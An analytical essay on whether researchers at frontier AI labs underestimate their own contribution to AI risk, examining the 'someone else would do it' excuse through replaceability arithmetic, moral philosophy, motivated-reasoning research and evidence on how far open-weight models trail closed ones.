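# Motivated reasoning and ordinary error in how AI lab researchers judge their own impact

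## What does it mean to underweight the impact of one's own work?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI systems in the world and are known in the field as frontier labs. Some of their researchers build this technology even though they believe it could do enormous harm, in the worst case human extinction. Their work falls roughly into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, and safety work, which aims to make them less dangerous, though many projects do some of both. One familiar justification for doing capabilities work despite fearing the technology is the replacement excuse: "if I don't do it, someone else will." Calling it an excuse here doesn't imply that it is a bad one. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied this reasoning, mostly in settings unrelated to AI. When an AI researcher uses it, people dispute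 whether it is true and, if it is false, why an intelligent person believes it.

Hanna, a hypothetical researcher of this kind, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten per cent. She works at a frontier lab on making training cheaper, so that the same budget buys a more capable model. She is good at the job, likes her colleagues and earns several times what a university would pay her. When a friend asks how she reconciles the job with that estimate, she says, "It would happen without me."

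### Cause, responsibility and permission

Hanna may be making a claim about cause, that if she resigned tomorrow, advanced AI would arrive at about the same time and be about as dangerous. She may be making a claim about responsibility, that little of whatever goes wrong is her fault. Or she may be making a claim about what to do, that she may as well stay.

People easily slide from the causal claim to the moral one. Judgements of responsibility depend partly on what could have happened if things had gone differently, including how easily someone else could have stepped in (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024, *If not me, then who?*). But a person can accept the causal claim and reject the moral one. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses before the company collapsed in 2001, said after serving his prison sentence that if he had refused, "they would have just found another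 CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), an experimental study of moral choices in groups, quotes his remark. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a starker example in which a hitman is about to shoot someone, and it is still wrong to shoot the victim a moment earlier. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that people can be responsible even for things they did not cause at all. If Sartorio is right, even a proof that Hanna's work causes nothing would not settle whether Hanna is responsible.

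Getting from "little changes if I leave" to "so I may stay" takes extra premises as well. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, supplies them for one case. His invented graduate, Sophie, becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company in order to give much of her salary to charity. Someone else would take the job if she turned it down, so the company probably emits about as much carbon dioxide either way, while her donations are a gain that her replacement would not have produced. Replaceability removes an objection to the job, and the donations supply the reason for taking it. MacAskill also limits the argument to careers he calls morally controversial, and does not defend "reprehensible" ones, such as working as a hit man, on the same grounds. (Where capabilities work belongs, for somebody who believes in a ten per cent chance of catastrophe, is not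 obvious.)

Hanna makes only the first half of Sophie's argument. She could add a second half by saying that her replacement would care less about safety. Boris Johnson made a similar argument in 2016, when he defended British arms sales to Saudi Arabia on the ground that less scrupulous Western suppliers would sell the arms instead. Falk and colleagues, who cite the speech, suspect that people often use such side benefits merely as excuses. Hanna could also accept that she changes little and resign anyway. 80,000 Hours mentions that a harmful career can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to follow. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results will not much care who else would have done them.

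The claim about cause is the only one that evidence about labs and labour markets could settle, even roughly, so anyone who says a researcher underweights their impact has to start with that claim.

### Counterfactual impact, replaceability and being pivotal

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person does something and what would have happened if they had not. 80,000 Hours uses the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If this surgeon had chosen a different career, another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so the counterfactual impact is less than a hundred lives.

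Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would have made the same contribution, and how much of it they would have made. In another of MacAskill's examples, Sophie is a doctor for a charity and saves ten lives a week. The next candidate, who is slightly less efficient, would have saved nine. Sophie is highly replaceable, and her counterfactual impact is one life a week, which is a tenth of the number she saves directly but still about fifty lives a year.

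A person is pivotal when their choice alone changes the outcome, given what everyone else does. If a committee of nine passes a motion five to four, each of the five is pivotal, because any one of them could have defeated it by voting the other way, but if the vote is eight to one, nobody is. Firing squads also keep any one member from being pivotal, as Falk and colleagues describe. Several people shoot although one bullet would be enough, and often one rifle, chosen at random, holds a blank, so no member can be sure of having fired a live round. This makes it easier to take part. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less responsible, or does less, because others share the situation.

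Hanna is almost certainly not pivotal for *whether* advanced AI arrives, but her work might affect *when* it arrives, or in what state. Unlike that yes-or-no outcome, the date can move by an hour or a month without any threshold being crossed. Someone who concludes that she has no impact because she is not pivotal overlooks these possible effects.

80,000 Hours, which did much to popularise replaceability, came to think that people were skipping steps of this sort. In a 2015 post, it kept the basic argument but pointed out that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount. Even if the true impact were half as large, a very harmful job would still do a lot of harm. The organisation apologised in the post for an earlier, "misleadingly simple" version, which it had sometimes used as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

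### Motivated reasoning and bounded rationality

Suppose that Hanna does skip a step. Psychology offers two broad accounts of why she might.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. In the classic paper on the subject, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the social psychologist Kunda distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer. People who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it, but they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that they would have searched differently if they had wanted the opposite answer.

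On this account, the replacement excuse is well suited to motivated reasoning because it is respectable, sometimes correct, and almost nobody can check it. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover discussed the worry that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the odd remedy of keeping the idea among specialists, according to class notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). Forty years later, 80,000 Hours wondered whether it would have done better not to draw attention to replaceability.

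Bounded rationality is sensible judgement under limits of time, information and computing power. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out the idea in 1955, and he introduced the term two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Economists had assumed that people know all their options and can compute which is best. Simon wanted a model that assumed only the information and computing power that real organisms have. In his chess example, sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than a hundred by searching only for positions that were clearly won, though shortcuts like this also miss things.

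Suppose Hanna, a researcher at an AI lab, asks what would happen if she left. The lab might fail to find anyone at the same salary, or might hire someone less able. Her replacement would leave a gap somewhere else, which a third person might or might not fill. She can't trace all of these effects, so she pictures another person at her desk. If she stops there, she will conclude that her leaving changes nothing, a mistake she could make even with no wish to believe it and nothing to gain from it.

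### Four explanations

There are, then, four candidate explanations for Hanna's belief, and for its being common among people like her.

1. The belief is correct. The lab has a queue of applicants nearly as good as she is, rival labs are chasing the same savings, and her departure would change very little.
2. It is an error made without any stake. She pictures the refilled desk and stops thinking, and she would make the same mistake about a stranger's job.
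3. It is an error driven by a stake. A truer estimate would threaten her salary, work she enjoys, or her picture of herself as a decent person, so she picks holes in the unwelcome estimates and lets the comfortable one pass.
4. It is a result of selection. People who already believed that their own contribution would make no difference took the job, and people who thought otherwise stayed away. The belief is then common inside labs although the job never changed anybody's mind.

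The experience of 80,000 Hours gives some support to the idea that people can underweight their impact without having a stake in doing so. It saw some people misuse replaceability to ignore the harm they would do in a harmful job, and others to ignore the good they would do at an effective charity. The organisation worried that it had put people off such charity jobs, including jobs on its own staff. A wish to feel innocent would not easily explain the second mistake, because people have no guilt to avoid when they do good. But the evidence is anecdotal, and people who talk themselves out of a badly paid charity job may also have a stake in that conclusion.

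Unlike the other three, selection can explain why a belief is common in a workplace without settling whether the belief is true or how people came to hold it before they joined. Hanna's future colleagues may have been right about their replaceability, made an innocent mistake, or talked themselves into the belief when they got the offer. People may also seek out workplaces because being replaceable gives them moral cover. Falk and Szech (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, raised the possibility that people deliberately choose environments that make them less pivotal. From response times and feelings of remorse, they inferred that the people who prefer such settings are mainly those in moral conflict, presumably because the settings let them behave selfishly and keep a good opinion of themselves. This is the closest evidence for selection,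 but it is limited because participants made one choice in an experiment, while a career in AI takes years and has many other attractions.

### Errors that follow interests

Motivated reasoning is a normal part of how people think. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people's commitments shape their beliefs, explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that it affects slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists at least sometimes fall into it. Hanna's training in machine learning probably doesn't make her immune. Asking whether an error came from motivated reasoning or ordinary cognition is therefore slightly misleading, unless "ordinary cognition" means only the shortcuts and errors people show even when they gain nothing from the answer. The two differ in whether the error follows the person's interests, so the question for Hanna is whether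 her estimate would have moved if her interests had pointed the other way.

A researcher's interests sometimes push her to overstate her impact instead. She may find it comfortable to tell a worried friend that anyone could do her job, but saying so at her annual review would count against her. Safety researchers have a similar reason to think their own work matters a great deal. We therefore can't assume that a personal stake leads people to understate their impact.

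Both kinds of error can also occur together in one person. In Kunda's account, motives affect reasoning only by influencing which memories and rules a person uses. Limited information might leave Hanna with several defensible rough estimates of the delay her resignation would cause, say a day, a week and three months, and her interests might then affect only which one she remembers. Reviewing the field in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) think it plausible that biased judgements usually come from a combination of wishes and prior beliefs, and that the two are hard to separate because people tend to believe what they also want. Kunda recounts that by the 1970s critics had shown that every experiment offered as proof of motivated reasoning could also be explained without motives, and some theorists concluded that the dispute could not be resolved.

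### Underweight compared with what?

Hanna underweights her impact if her estimate of it is lower than the true value, so somebody has to estimate that value before accusing her of bias. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that nobody can recognise a biased judgement without knowing what an unbiased one would look like, and they complain that many studies of motivated reasoning leave this unclear. Suppose Hanna thinks that her resignation would delay advanced AI by a day. If the best estimate is also a day, she is right, even if the belief suits her. If the best estimate is a month, she is out by a factor of thirty, and then it makes sense to ask why. Her salary gives her a motive to underestimate the delay, but we can't use it to work out how long the delay would be.

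Her past experience further complicates the accusation. She may have watched a dozen good colleagues leave and seen their projects carry on, which would make her sceptical of an argument that individuals matter. Some philosophers and psychologists would call that scepticism rational, since she is weighing a new argument against a lot of old evidence. Others reply that old evidence deserves this much trust only if she gathered it fairly, and she probably did not look for the projects that died when someone left.

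Underweighting also covers more than underestimating. Hanna could get the day right and still treat it as zero when she decides what to do, although a day may matter a great deal if the technology is as dangerous as she thinks. She could also be too sure of her estimate. Nobody knows precisely what would happen if she left, so a fair estimate is a range, possibly a wide one with a low middle. If she says flatly, "It would happen without me", she ignores the upper end of that range. Her critics can likewise ignore the lower end, and they have interests of their own. Kahan warns that people may notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

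## How does "someone else would do it" make a contribution look small?

When Hanna pictures another person at her desk, she is doing a rough subtraction: what the lab gets with her, less what it would get without her. Two numbers go into it. Let r be the chance that the lab would fill her post if she left, and let s be the share of her output that the new person would deliver. Without her, the lab can expect r × s of what she produces now, so the fraction of her work that depends on her is

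1 − r·s

"It would happen without me" is exactly right only if r·s equals 1, which normally means the lab would certainly find a replacement who is just as good. In MacAskill's example, a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine. Here r = 1 and s = 0.9, so the formula gives the same difference of one life in ten.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Hanna's lab is very likely to refill her post, so r = 0.95, and her replacement would be nearly as good, so s = 0.9. Multiplying r by s gives 0.855, so 14.5 per cent of her work would not have happened without her.

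Hanna's lab has 2,000 people who contribute equally to its progress. A year has 8,760 hours, so each person accounts for 4.38 hours of that progress, or about 263 minutes. Hanna's 14.5 per cent of this is about 38 minutes, which is how far she moves the lab forward by working there for a year.

Suppose that if advanced AI arrived a month sooner, people would have less time to make it safe, and the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion of us would rise by 0.1 percentage points. Arriving a month sooner would then cause 8 million expected deaths. Hanna's year of work brings advanced AI forward by 38 minutes, a little under a thousandth of a month, so it would cause about 7,000 expected deaths.

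"Expected" means averaged over the possibilities. On these numbers, Hanna's year almost certainly doesn't affect whether the catastrophe happens, but there is a chance of slightly under one in a million that it decides the outcome for everyone.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If r and s are both 0.99, the toll falls to about 950. If the lab has only a 50% chance of filling the post, with someone 80% as good, the toll rises to nearly 29,000. The true values for AI researchers are hard to measure. The example also assumes that one lab's progress is the world's progress. If rivals would soon have found the same savings, a month gained at Hanna's lab might bring advanced AI forward by only a few days, and the toll would shrink in proportion. This is the replacement excuse applied to companies instead of people, and assessing it requires separate values of r and s.

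The same arithmetic applies to benefits. Suppose that a month's acceleration would also save a million lives, because new medicines would arrive a month earlier. Hanna's 38 minutes would then save about 870 lives, compared with the 7,000 on the harm side. If the medicines saved ten million, her share would be 8,700, and her job would do more good than harm. As long as r·s is below 1, replaceability shrinks the harm and the benefit by the same factor, so it can't turn a bad job into a good one. The discount also applies when a colleague tells Hanna that she is helping to cure cancer.

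### How a small number becomes zero

A researcher can easily get from 14.5 per cent to nothing by setting s to 1 without noticing. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an online essay about AI companies, says in a footnote that a company replacing someone loses time and gets a less skilled person, since otherwise it would have hired that person already. The second point doesn't necessarily follow, because interviews are noisy and a growing lab may have hired the runner-up as well. But the delay alone can matter. If Hanna's post stands empty for three months and an equally able newcomer then works at half speed for another three, the lab gets only 62.5 per cent of her output in the first year. With r at 0.95, her counterfactual share for that year is about 41 per cent.

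80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also points out that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that a confident claim of low impact needs a much more detailed analysis, such as the one it carried out for doctors. Even MacAskill, in making the case for replaceability, guessed that only half the benefit of a typical graduate's charity work would happen anyway. He called this guess conservative and used it to calculate that the graduate could do forty times as much good by earning money and funding two charity workers at charities ten times as effective.

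People also forget that the replacement has to come from somewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, calls the comparison between a worker and one hypothetical replacement the "Simple Analysis", and criticises it because one hire sets off a chain of others. Suppose that Hanna's replacement, Ivo, comes from a rival AI lab, which then replaces him with somebody from outside the field, and that r and s are the same at both steps. AI research loses 14.5 per cent of Hanna's output in her job and, on average, another 12.4 per cent in Ivo's old one. The total is 1 − (r·s)², or about 27 per cent, which raises her 38 minutes to 71. With a third lab in the chain the figure is 37 per cent, and if every replacement came from another AI job it would approach the whole of her output, since the field would be one researcher short.

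If Ivo had come from a hedge fund instead, the second loss would fall on the hedge fund. If he had come from a safety team, Hanna's departure would have meant less safety work in the world. Whatever Hanna does next also counts toward the total.

Finally, people round small contributions down to nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains one version of this, which Jonathan Glover called a "size illusion". Somebody correctly sees that a donation won't make a significant difference to a famine, then wrongly concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone. A decade of AI development is the wrong comparison for thirty-eight minutes, which look tiny beside it.

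Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed ignoring small chances as one of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". He allowed that a one-in-a-million chance may be too small to consider when only one life is at risk. But it matters when a nuclear engineer faces the same chance of killing a million people, or when many engineers each ignore such chances, for many components, every day. In his voting example, he put the chance that one vote in a large, marginal state decides an American presidential election at about one in a hundred million. With two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person, so an altruist should vote if electing that candidate is worth more to the average American than half the trouble of voting.

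Hanna's case resembles the engineer's, with a similar probability but eight thousand times as many people at risk. Nobody has measured whether a month's acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the answer is only as reliable as that guess. But doubt about the guess is no particular reason to assume the added risk is zero.

In a 1975 paper, published in authorised Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), Glover told a story about effects too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each bandit still gets a hundred beans, but with a clear conscience, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers are exactly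 as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, a person who contributes an unnoticeable amount should count it as a fraction of the harm rather than as zero, unless they are certain that the total will never grow large enough to notice.

### Is the average a fair guess?

Glover contrasted the beans with elections, in which most votes could go missing without changing the result. The worked example assumes that AI progress is like the beans, with every contributor moving the date a little. But some decisions at a lab are more like elections. A lab either starts a large training run this month or waits, and most of the savings Hanna finds may not change that decision, though one might.

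In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that this changes less than one might think. He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four out of 25 customers have no effect on the farm, and the twenty-fifth triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know which one she is has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of her purchase is that one chicken suffers, the same as if the butcher ordered a chicken after every sale. Bigger crates don't change this, because the chance of triggering an order falls as the size of the order rises. In general, if n people's acts together do harm B and good g, each act has an expected value of (g − B)/n.

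If Kagan is right, Hanna can use her average share even though progress comes in jumps. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks Kagan is often wrong. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. So there is a tipping point, but a customer who knows all this knows they have virtually no chance of being buyer number 18,001. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero shirts, far below the average. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as supermarket meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food. The chance of tipping the outcome depends mostly on how far away the nearest tipping point is, and people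 often know something about that.

AI labs may have buffers too. If a lab's next model has to wait for a delivery of chips, a researcher who finishes a week early doesn't get the model out any sooner. Dividing progress by 2,000 would then overstate what one more researcher adds.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move the tipping points further apart but don't remove them. The estimate then depends on whether the rare effect grows enough to compensate, and Hedden thinks Budolfson looks for that effect over too short a period. A rancher may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever the price, but lower profits leave less money for next year's herd and may push some ranchers out of the business. Hedden also explains that the T-shirt case is so persuasive because the customer knows both the tipping point and the sales record. Someone with that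 much information will usually find that their act has no effect, and occasionally that it has an enormous one. Knowing only that there is slack somewhere doesn't reduce the estimate to zero. Norcross, a philosopher whose version of the argument Budolfson criticised along with Kagan's, also argues that the more complicated mechanisms don't undermine the calculations.

Budolfson is right that dividing a total isn't enough to work out a marginal effect. But Hanna would need detailed knowledge of her lab to use his objection, and that knowledge might raise the estimate. For example, the chips might be sitting idle while the whole project waits for her. The 38 minutes is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who doesn't know the lab well, though an insider can often do better.

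### George, Schindler and the runner-up

In the most famous philosophical case about replacement, the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams described it in 1973, and the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it for students. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with much more zeal.

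The other candidate's greater zeal makes s greater than 1. If he is certain to take the job (r = 1) and would produce 1.2 times as much as George (s = 1.2), then 1 − r·s is −0.2, and George would slow the research down by joining it. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”*, Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences alone, would have to tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's integrity, which gives him a strong reason to refuse a job that goes against his deepest commitments, even if refusing makes the outcome worse.

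Williams stipulated that George really is replaceable and asked whether that settles what George should do, so Hanna can't learn from the case whether her own impact is zero.

In Williams's second case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by personally shooting a twentieth, who will die in any case. Glover, who defended the consequentialist side, thought Williams gave too much importance to keeping one's own hands clean. He said we might admire a man who could not bring himself to shoot, but would think less of one who explained that he had read Williams and wanted to keep his integrity, even if it meant letting nineteen people die.

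But Glover did not think "someone else will" excused the weapons scientist. The same defence would cover the hired killer and the guard at a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found for those jobs. He considered everything else that changes when a person refuses. The scientist could look for useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal on principle would also do a little to discredit the field among colleagues, whereas the candidates he beat to the job would only have complained about the shortage of posts. And he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

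Some of these effects can reinforce themselves. Glover called them spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes the next more likely to sell. Hanna's resignation might similarly make it easier for a colleague to resign, and the formula 1 − r·s leaves this out. Nobody knows how large the effect would be. Glover admitted that side effects don't always outweigh the reasons to take a job. A scientist with no standing among his peers, a large family and no other prospects might do best to take it.

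MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, but says that many people who take controversial jobs in order to give money away are not in George's position. Some have no deep commitment against the industry. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner might loathe oil companies only because their staff usually harm the climate, when the campaigner could do more for the climate by joining one and donating. MacAskill also argues that Friedrich Engels, who hated working in a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing, was acting on his principles rather than betraying them.

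His other historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have. This matters for Hanna because MacAskill's defence works best when the person does no more harm than the replacement would. Sophie, MacAskill's petrochemical engineer, would probably meet that condition.

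Hanna might fail the test. If cheaper training is dangerous, then the better she is at her job, the more harm she does, and a lab that picks the best candidate picks the one who will do the most harm. She could meet MacAskill's condition by working badly on purpose, as Schindler did. But Glover, who considered a scientist who works just hard enough to keep his job, warned that a person who keeps up a deception at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. If she does the job well, she needs to produce a benefit that her replacement would not have produced and that outweighs the extra harm, such as large donations or a real influence on safety. MacAskill also thinks the good must outweigh the harm by more than a little to justify doing harm that would not otherwise have happened.

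### Two shooters

So far the replacement has been someone who would act only if the first person didn't. In Parfit's Case One, both people act. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say, "If I hadn't fired, he would have died anyway." If an act is wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither X nor Y has done anything wrong, even though they killed a man.

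Parfit thought that conclusion absurd and traced it to another of the five mistakes he had identified, the assumption that only the effects of each single act matter. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. But according to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denies that consequentialists need to avoid the supposed mistake, and Eggleston argues that Parfit is committed to the view that merely taking part in something can matter morally, which fits badly with Parfit's other arguments.

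The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the result among the participants instead. Each participant's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. Whoever shoots first adds one death and the other adds none, so X and Y each average half a death. The method also handles the opposite case, in which two people must both turn a key to set off a bomb that kills one person.

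| | Either person is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 1 |

People's counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to the total outcome. In one case they add up to no deaths and in the other to two, although one person died in each. Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for dividing credit and blame.

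Shapley values are a poor guide to what to do next. Parfit did not discuss them, but he attacked the similar idea that each person in a group produces an equal share of the result. In his First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four are already going. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. By joining, the fifth gets an equal share of twenty lives, which beats ten, but the ten die and the miners would have been saved anyway. In the Second Rescue Mission, only four people are available and all four are necessary. Each one's share is now 25 lives, so a rescuer who could save fifty people elsewhere would seem to do better by leaving, although the hundred would then die. Shapley values are the same as equal shares in both cases, so choosing by them leads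 to the same mistakes. Kagan also objects to equal shares because a person's share has no particular connection with what that person's act changed.

Applying the Shapley value to Hanna is also difficult because somebody has to decide who counts as a participant. If she and Ivo are the only two, with one desk between them, she gets 57 per cent of the responsibility for the work at that desk and he gets 43 per cent, even if he never took the job. If there are more applicants like Ivo, her share falls back towards 14.5 per cent. It seems odd to blame people for work they would have done but didn't. If only the 2,000 people who worked at the lab count, each is responsible for an equal share of the year's progress, which is 263 minutes instead of 38, and for 48,000 expected deaths instead of 7,000.

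Hanna could reasonably use both numbers. The 38 minutes, corrected for everything they leave out, are closer to what she needs when deciding whether to resign. The larger figure is better for judging what she has been part of. Someone who uses the 38 minutes for that purpose has made no arithmetical mistake, but has assigned most of the blame to people who didn't take the job.

### A company of reluctant employees

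The gap between one person's effect and a group's can also help explain how a company behaves. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts with a simplified choice in which an AI company can either take a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world or accept the certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so a company that cared only about money would take the risk. The staff would die too, so one might expect them to stop it.

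Suppose that every employee wants to stop the company's gamble, but the company dismisses anyone who objects and hires somebody who will comply. An employee who objects loses the job, and the gamble goes ahead anyway. Unless employees can coordinate with one another and with the people the company might hire next, each has a reason to go along, and the company does what none of them wanted. This can happen even if no employee is greedy or confused. Each could correctly calculate that the product of r and s is close to 1.

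They would go wrong only if they applied the answer to the whole staff. The number r applies when one person leaves and everyone else stays. A lab that has a 95 per cent chance of replacing one researcher can't replace 2,000 in the same week. If each of the 2,000 counted 14.5 per cent of their work as their contribution and they added up the results, they would conclude that the lab would lose about a seventh of its progress if they all resigned, when it would probably come to a halt.

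The essay describes this as one possible mechanism, alongside others such as hiring people who already think the risk is low, and doesn't measure how much any of them matters inside real companies. Its author allows that such dynamics might make behaviour more responsible overall. The footnote about delay and skill advises refusing to comply anyway, because the company does lose something when it has to replace people.

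Parfit described a solution for groups in this position, in which each person promises to act if all the others make the same promise. Nobody gives up a job for nothing, since the agreement takes effect only when everyone has joined. It requires people to talk to and trust one another, and Parfit thought a large group would find unanimity hard to reach. At a lab, applicants would also have to make the promise, though they don't work there yet and may want the jobs.

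## How replaceable is a researcher at an AI lab in fact?

The values used for Hanna, r = 0.95 and s = 0.9, were invented and could be badly wrong. Measuring them properly would require removing researchers from labs at random and watching what happened. Nobody has done that, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns scientists who worked long before modern AI.

### Discoveries made twice

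The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that most discoveries are made independently by more than one person, or would have been if the first had been slower. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases of independent discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton suspected that other scientists had also been pursuing most of the discoveries credited to one person but stopped before finishing, because scientists normally drop a project when they read that somebody else has the result.

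If he was right, r is close to 1 for almost any scientific idea. But the replacement may be slow. Only about a fifth of Merton's cases fell within one year, and about a third were spread over ten years or more. His list also necessarily left out anything that only one person ever found, so we can't use it to estimate how many discoveries would have been delayed indefinitely.

Merton thought that great scientists were still special, because replacing one would take many others. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently. The world would have had each of them without him, but it took about thirty other scientists to duplicate them all.

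In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. If either company had not existed, the world would have had the result at about the same time. This is good evidence that one lab can replace another, but weaker evidence about individual researchers, because both labs grew out of the same research literature and had large staffs building their models.

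The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, extend the argument to technology as a whole in their 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. They point to simultaneous inventions and to civilisations that developed many of the same things without contact, and argue that societies almost never give up a technology that offers large and unique economic advantages. They conclude that full automation is coming regardless of who takes part. The founders have an obvious stake in this conclusion, which doesn't make it wrong. But they accept that people can make full automation happen sooner, and Hanna's 38 minutes concern the timing.

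Even if someone else would have found a researcher's result, the field might not have moved as fast without her. Suppose Hanna finds a way to save memory in March, and Ivo, at a rival lab, would have found the same trick in June. Word gets out, so Ivo spends the spring solving a different problem. Without Hanna, the field gets the memory trick in June and Ivo's other result even later. Her absence would still slow the field if all her ideas were replaceable in this way, because whoever replaced them would have to put off other work.

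The loss is smaller if Ivo doesn't hear about the trick and spends the spring rediscovering it. Economists who study growth call this duplication "stepping on toes". Labs that keep secrets while pursuing the same savings probably do a lot of it. Duplication means an extra researcher adds less than an average share.

### What a three-month lag shows

Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Comparing these with the best closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly other companies can reproduce what the leaders have done.

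Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap was similar in earlier years. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

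Other measures give similar answers. On an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where a finding from October listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in the same area, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

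If the leading lab shut down tomorrow and its followers kept their present speed, another lab would reach where the leader is now in about three months. Several closed labs are close to the front, so the delay might be only weeks. This limits how much any one lab's lead can matter, and therefore how much any one employee's contribution to that lead can matter.

But the followers might progress more slowly without the leader. They can read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' outputs and learn from its releases what is possible. A short lag may therefore measure how long copying takes, while the replacement excuse depends on how long the followers would take to get there alone. Anthropic seems to think copying matters. When the evaluation group METR examined the company's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, saying it could speed up other developers, though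 companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

The lag between open and closed models also doesn't measure how fast the whole field is moving. If every AI lab lost a tenth of its researchers, open models might still be three months behind closed ones, with both arriving later. So a three-month lag is a decent reason for Hanna to say that her lab is replaceable, but it does little to show that AI researchers as a whole are.

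### Scientists who disappeared

Economists have studied what happens when chance or politics suddenly removes a scientist. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 academic stars in the life sciences who died early and unexpectedly. Since nobody could plan for these deaths, the loss itself probably caused any later change in the collaborators' work. The collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The size of the fall depended much more on how close a collaborator's ideas were to the star's than on physical or social closeness.

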